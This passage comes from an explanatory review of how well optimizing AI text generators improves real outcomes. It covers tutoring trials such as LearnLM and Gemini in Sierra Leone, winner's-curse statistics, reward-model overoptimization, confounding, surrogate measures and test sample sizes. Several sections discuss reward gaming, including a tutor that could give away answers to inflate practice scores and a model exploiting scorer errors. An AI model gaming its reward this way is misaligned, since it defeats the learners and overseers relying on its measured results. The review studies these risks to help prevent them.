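The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question before receiving any help with it. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points below the tutors to 12.4 points above them. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. Its lead over prewritten hints is much more certain.

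The table also shows how much a reward based on the student's next answer could overstate learning. Human tutors beat the hints by 26 points when students retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. A student can get a retry right by following the tutor's last message or by ruling out the option that was wrong before. LearnLM and the human tutors were almost tied on the retry, so that measure would also have missed most of any difference between them.

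The trial tested LearnLM only under teacher supervision. Seventeen qualified teachers checked every message before it reached a student. They approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts after changing at most a couple of characters, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Nearly half of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. Without the teachers, some of those students might have given up. The teachers also learned new ways to explain things from supervising LearnLM. They may have used these when they tutored alone, which would have made the difference between supervised LearnLM and teachers alone look smaller.

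### Larger trials in 2026

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial, run in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. It enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their math lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of students shared a device, and their teachers planned the lessons and led discussions. An outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

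Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes (interval 0.027 to 0.488), roughly the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, describes this as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so large for eight weeks because the conversion assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,423 students, about 81% of those enrolled, had complete test data, and there was no link between dropping out and using Gemini.

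Stronger students benefited more. Google estimated that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. A system rewarded for average scores could therefore succeed while barely helping the students who most need a tutor.

The trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary ones, so it measured the combined effect of the model, the devices, the work in pairs and the lesson format. Teachers in both groups received the same training, which rules out teacher training as an explanation for any difference. No group used an ordinary chatbot in the same kind of lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much Google's fine-tuning for teaching contributed.

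Two other projects measured whether AI helps students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better on supervised, in-person exams. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring by how much people improved on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It found AI and human tutoring equivalent to within a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors used two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching. They never saw the final test, so they couldn't raise scores by revealing its questions.

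### The untested step

No trial appears to have tested whether a tutor trained on predicted learning improves what students actually learn. The teams that trained tutors with simulated students or forecasts of correct answers did not give exams to human learners. The tutors that improved exam results relied on prompts, instructors' designs or more general training in how to teach. LearnLM, for instance, was trained on a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data, according to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues.

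A study reported by The Hechinger Report comes closer, but it adapted the exercises rather than the tutor's writing. All students used the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while the system continuously adjusted the difficulty for the rest. Students with the personalized order did better on the final exam, so the choice of problems may deserve as much attention as the wording of hints.

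Developers could also train on real students' later answers instead of using a simulated student. Eedi's platform, which hundreds of British schools use, already records whether a student gets the next topic right. If two tutors truly differed by 5.5 percentage points on that measure, an experiment would need about 1,200 sessions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Learning which individual replies helped would take far more sessions. Eedi has announced another randomized trial, with the education company Imagine Learning, in the United States for 2026.

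## Why predicted gains overstate real ones, and how real ones are measured

A scorer that chooses the best of several drafts tends to choose one it has scored too highly, so that draft usually does worse with real readers than its score suggested. Simple statistics give the size of this shortfall when new drafts resemble the texts the scorer learned from. The shortfall grows when training moves the language model's writing away from those texts, when the scorer attributes to a text an effect that came from its audience, or when it predicts a short-term reaction that doesn't lead to the intended result.

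### Choosing drafts with a weak scorer

Suppose a model writes n drafts and a developer publishes the one with the highest predicted outcome. If predicted and true outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the published draft beats the average draft by

predicted gain = e(n)

true gain = r × e(n)

The predicted gain is in standard deviations of the predictions, and the true gain is in standard deviations of the true outcomes. Here e(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The factor r appears because drafts with predictions one standard deviation above the mean have true outcomes that average only r standard deviations above the mean.

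Researchers often report how often a scorer picks the better of two texts instead of a correlation. Greiner's relation, a formula for normal data that appears in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017), allows a conversion. If the scorer picks the better text with probability p, then

r = sin(π(p − 1/2))

Meta's reward model for ads was right about 57% of the time, which implies a correlation (r) of about 0.22 between predicted and true outcomes. If a scorer this accurate rated ten drafts, the highest-scoring one would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in predicted outcome but only 0.34 above it in true outcome. With a scorer that was right 75% of the time, r would be 0.71 and the true gain would be 1.09 standard deviations.

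Improving the scorer is usually a better use of effort than writing more drafts. At 57% accuracy, going from ten drafts to a hundred raises the true gain from 0.34 to 0.55. Raising the accuracy to 62% achieves the same gain with only ten drafts.

The overstatement is worst when developers read the score as a direct measurement of the outcome. If a score equals the true outcome plus independent noise, the real share of the apparent gain is r², where r is the correlation between score and outcome. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls r² the reliability of the score. At r = 0.5, the best of ten drafts appears to be 3.1 standard deviations better than average but is really 0.77 better, a quarter as much. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A scorer that shrinks its forecasts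 to allow for uncertainty avoids this bias, at least for texts like those it learned from.

The formula for the true gain assumes that r describes different drafts for the same situation, not replies to different comments. Even if that holds, a gain of 0.34 standard deviations is a small improvement when all ten drafts would work about equally well, because the standard deviation of their true outcomes is then small.

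Noise in the measured outcome lowers r without making the scorer worse. For example, ads with an average click-through rate of 3% might have true rates that vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If each text has 2,000 views, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of 0.49 points, and only 38% of their variance is real. A correlation of 0.22 with the measured rates implies a correlation of about 0.35 with the true rates (0.22 / √0.38).

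The expected gain in clicks for the best of ten is about 0.16 percentage points in both calculations, because the lower correlation is multiplied by a larger standard deviation. A developer who multiplied the lower correlation by the smaller standard deviation would underestimate the gain at 0.10 points.

### Choosing prompts on small tests

Developers who test several prompts and keep the best one face the same problem, even if they measure real results instead of predicting them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and math tasks. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. Most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse.

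The final version's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A short calculation shows why the size of the set matters so much. If four versions are equally good, and any two of them give different results on 10% of items, the best one will look better than their average by about

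e(4) × √(0.05 / number of items)

This is 5.8 points with 16 items and 1.4 points with 256. Reusing the same items in later rounds can add to the error.

### Why the score and the outcome come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that the true outcome can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. If random noise were the only problem, stronger selection would still improve the true outcome, though by less than the score suggested. Most later research on overoptimization stems from this experiment.

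Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so a reward model with six billion weights played the part of the human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of texts, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether the texts had really improved. They found that two formulas fit the results:

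true gain from best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

true gain from RL = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant a describes how quickly the texts improve at first, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values of a and b. After fitting the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 drafts, the researchers found that it also held with up to 60,000.

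For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The true gain then peaks at 1.0 standard deviation when d = 2 (a KL of 4), which takes about 150 drafts. Choosing the best of ten drafts already gives a gain of 0.83. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, but reaching that point would take about 24 million drafts. RL can move a model much farther from its starting point, though it uses more KL for the same improvement.

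Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers in the training data may be better because they contain more information, so the reward model learns to favor length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length doesn't make them better.

A small example shows how a useful score can lead a model astray. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), an imaginary model writes a good text 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score correctly ranks the two common texts and overrates the rare one. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts has these results:

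| Number of drafts | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With five drafts, the bad text appears only 10% of the time, and selection mostly replaces mediocre texts with good ones. The bad text appears 87% of the time with a hundred drafts, and selection picks it whenever it appears.

A test that selects from a few drafts can therefore miss a scoring fault that ruins selection from many. If the scorer greatly overrates one draft in 1,000, a set of ten drafts includes one 1% of the time, but a set of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that such errors can be practically undetectable in small sets and still erase the entire benefit of selection in large ones. More generally, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimization becomes useless or even harmful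 when very large scoring errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true quality.

### How much data and training help

More data makes a reward model harder to exploit, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the raters. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. They also proved a limit on the true gain in a simplified model, where the answers' true values are independent draws from a normal distribution:

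true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If q is 1%, the limit with 600 comparisons is 2.3 standard deviations, however far training moves the model. With 300,000 comparisons it is 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. A KL above 2.6 with the smaller dataset, or 8.7 with the larger one, can't raise the limit any further, so training can stop there.

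The best true gains in the experiments closely followed the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. But log M itself fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the comparisons were noisy. The results clearly show diminishing returns but don't establish the exact curve. Both these experiments and the one by Gao and colleagues used a larger model in place of human raters, so neither measured errors that come from what people overlook.

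Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

A KL penalty limits the damage, but it may have only the same effect as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues added one, it did not produce better texts at any distance from the starting model, though they warn that other settings might give different results. Collecting new ratings for the trained model's own texts is more promising, because it corrects the scorer on the kind of text the model now writes. By their formula, dividing the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the true gain. This estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and the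 extra rounds don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise.

### Confounding in records of past conversations

People in past conversations chose what to write and what to read. A scorer trained on records of these conversations can therefore learn to predict outcomes from who was talking to whom instead of from the effect of the wording.

Suppose a friendly forum and a hostile forum have 1,000 threads each. Threads calm down 80% of the time in the friendly forum and 20% of the time in the hostile one, regardless of how people reply. In the friendly forum, 90% of replies are questions and 10% are scoldings, while in the hostile forum these proportions are reversed. Across both forums, threads then calm down after 74% of questions but only 26% of scoldings, even though the kind of reply has no effect.

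Matching removes this error by comparing questions and scoldings only within the same forum. Reweighting also removes it, by making rare cases count for more. It weights each reply by one divided by the probability of that kind of reply in that forum, so a question counts ten times in the hostile forum and 1.1 times in the friendly one. After weighting, calm follows each kind of reply 50% of the time.

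Reweighting requires a record of everything that affected both the reply and the outcome, and at least a few replies of each kind in every forum. Matching two texts from the same ad, as Meta did, doesn't require a record of the features they share, but it doesn't correct for differences in when the texts ran or who saw them.

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin and colleagues define the goal as the average outcome if everyone in a population read a given text. Ordinary records show only the average among people who did read it. The researchers prove that the two match, and that data on old texts can predict the results of a new model, if three assumptions hold:

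- Chance decides who reads which text.
- Any text that the new model might write had some chance of appearing in the data.
- A person's response doesn't depend on what other people read.

Under these assumptions, researchers can estimate how well a new model would do without showing anyone its texts. They weight each outcome by how much more often the new model would write that text:

estimated result = average of (outcome × probability under the new model / probability in the experiment)

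Suppose an experiment used equal numbers of scoldings and questions, and 30% of the scoldings and 60% of the questions led to calm. A new model would write questions 90% of the time and scoldings 10% of the time. Scoldings get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and questions a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so the estimated rate of calm for the new model is 0.5 × 0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 60% = 57%.

The method gets much less precise with real texts, because small changes in token probabilities multiply across a reply. If the new model is 10% more likely to choose each of the 50 tokens in a reply, that reply gets a weight of about 117, so a few such replies can determine the estimate.

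Lin and colleagues therefore combine the weights with an outcome model, which predicts the result for any text. They apply the weights only to the outcome model's errors in the experiment, then add the weighted average error to the outcome model's average prediction for the new model's texts. This estimate is correct on average if either the outcome model or the experiment's probabilities are correct. In the example above, suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 50% for every reply. Its errors (actual minus predicted) are −20 points for scoldings and +10 for questions. The weighted average error is 0.5 × 0.2 × (−20) + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 = 7 points, and adding this to 50% gives the correct 57%.

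Their main test used ratings from people who had read randomly assigned texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong and said how strongly the United States should support the protesters. The researchers reversed these ratings to imitate extreme confounding, then trained outcome models on them. A language model trained only on such an outcome model's predictions got worse, but one trained with the combined method, which also used the correct randomized ratings, did not.

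The study used GPT-4 to judge which texts were better. People given the same task barely agreed with each other (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) or with GPT-4 (0.22). The study is good evidence that confounded data can mislead training, but weak evidence about how much the method would change readers' opinions.

A small experiment can thus be more important than a huge log. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) examines records in which users choose their own model and something unrecorded about them affects both that choice and the outcome. Under the paper's assumptions, randomized outcome data and simulated outputs from each model are enough to identify the effect of switching models, and the logs only make the estimate more precise. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) similarly recommends targeted interventions over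 relying on the preferences users happen to express, because differences between users can also confound a reward model.

### When a short-term measure can replace a long-term one

Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in medical trials. A surrogate must predict the final outcome, and once its value is known, the treatment must provide no further information:

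P(final outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(final outcome | surrogate)

Clicks on an ad meet this condition for purchases if people who click are equally likely to buy whichever text they saw. Suppose an old text gets 31 clicks per 1,000 views and a new one gets 33. If 5% of the people who click on either text buy, sales rise from 1.55 to 1.65 per 1,000 views, which is the same percentage increase as for clicks. If the new text attracts more curious people and only 4.6% of them buy, sales fall to 1.52 even though clicks rise.

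A strong correlation between clicks and sales in past data can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what happens when a new text changes who clicks. Practice scores were misleading in the same way in the Turkish tutoring experiment, where students who used an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse on the exam.

A single surrogate rarely captures every way a treatment works. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Researchers use older data to learn how short-term measures together predict the long-term outcome. They then use that relationship to predict the outcome for both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

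Suppose that old school records give the prediction

exam score = 20 + 0.1 × practice score + 0.5 × score on a quiz without help

If a new tutor raises practice scores by 20 points and lowers quiz scores by 6, the predicted effect on the exam is 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 point. Someone who looked only at practice scores would have expected an improvement.

The index is accurate only if the measures together meet Prentice's condition and still predict the exam as they did in the old records. Training a tutor to raise the index can break both conditions. In the old records, practice scores rose mostly because students learned. A tutor that gives away the answers could raise practice scores by 50 points and the index by 5 without teaching anything. The index might still have correctly compared a dozen ordinary tutors before training, because none of them had learned to exploit it.

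Developers could reduce this risk by giving more weight to measures that are hard to manipulate, such as the quiz without help. They could also give the real exam to a small random group of students after each round of training and compare the results with the index. If predicted scores rise and exam scores don't, the index is no longer a valid surrogate for that tutor.

### Separate graders and new participants

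The scorer that supplied the reward can't show whether optimization has exploited its mistakes, so the shared classifier in Hong and colleagues' counterspeech experiment was a weak check. A separate grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Arbuzov calculates that 12 judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging their scores still reduces random variation to 29% of a single judge's, so the panel's scores look much more consistent but remain almost as biased. Language models trained on similar data may form such a panel.

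Measuring real readers' reactions avoids this problem if those reactions are the outcome of interest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with human judgments that were not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. The participants should be new, because a reward model may have learned the tastes of the people whose judgments trained it. The topics should also be new, because otherwise the test may only show that the model has memorized which arguments worked on the old topics.

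Researchers also need fresh data to estimate the effect of the message they choose. If eight messages are equally good and the standard error for each is 1 percentage point, the one that scores highest will seem, on average, 1.4 points better than it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that choosing the right version and estimating its value are separate problems. The highest-scoring message may still be the right choice, even though its measured advantage is a poor forecast of what it will achieve. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

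### How many people a test needs

Randomly assigning people to texts removes systematic differences between groups, but it doesn't remove chance. For a comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent observations needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers need roughly 120,000 independent impressions per group to distinguish click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the rates in Meta's test. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of impressions needed.

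Impressions are rarely independent. Jiang and colleagues randomized advertisers, and two views of the same bakery's ads have more in common than views of ads from a bakery and a law firm. If each advertiser has m impressions, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar impressions from the same advertiser are. An ICC of 0.01 means that advertisers' true click-through rates have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 impressions per advertiser, the factor is 11, and each group needs about 1.3 million impressions from 1,300 advertisers. Getting more impressions from the same advertisers hardly helps, because even with unlimited impressions the test would need about 1,200 advertisers per group.

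These figures assume that all advertisers are the same size, but Meta's were extremely unequal. Even with over 17,000 advertisers per group, Meta's test only just detected the difference. If the true effect equals the estimate, a repeat would need about 29,000 advertisers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Effects that spread between readers

Standard comparisons assume that a text affects only the person or thread that received it. In a forum, users read several threads and react to each other, so this assumption can easily fail.

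Suppose researchers post replies in half of a forum's threads. Each reply prevents four abusive comments in its own thread, but the people it drives away post two extra abusive comments in a thread without a reply. Comparing the two groups suggests a benefit of six comments per thread, although the average across the forum has fallen by only one. Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If users who see a good reply behave better everywhere, the threads without replies improve too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

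Advertising has a similar problem. A better ad may win a customer from a competitor, so one advertiser's gain may partly disappear when everyone adopts the same tool.

Researchers can reduce spillovers by randomizing whole forums, classrooms or markets, if few people move between them. They can measure spillovers by varying the share of threads that receive replies, for example 20% in some forums and 80% in others. If threads without replies become more hostile in the 80% forums than in the 20% forums, the replies are probably pushing abuse into them. Both designs need many groups, because ten forums with a million users still provide only ten randomly assigned units.

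### Side effects chosen in advance

Researchers who measure only the intended outcome can easily miss harm, but the more side effects they check, the more likely they are to find one by chance. If they check ten independent side effects at the 5% level and none is real, they still have a 40% chance of finding at least one. Preregistration, which means publishing the planned measurements and analyses before seeing the data, lets readers tell planned findings from lucky ones. It also reveals failures. In Hu and Tang's preregistered study, larger test sets led to better instructions on one task but not on another, and stricter rules for accepting changes didn't improve the final results.

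Detecting rare harms often takes a larger sample than measuring the main outcome. Reviewers have to read about 3,000 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects one text in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a fault's frequency from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 texts from each model, more than twice the 1,024 per task that El and Zou had for their sales pitches and campaign messages.

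Average scores can hide such differences. In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary RL quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. A method that searched for bad completions and trained against them reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.
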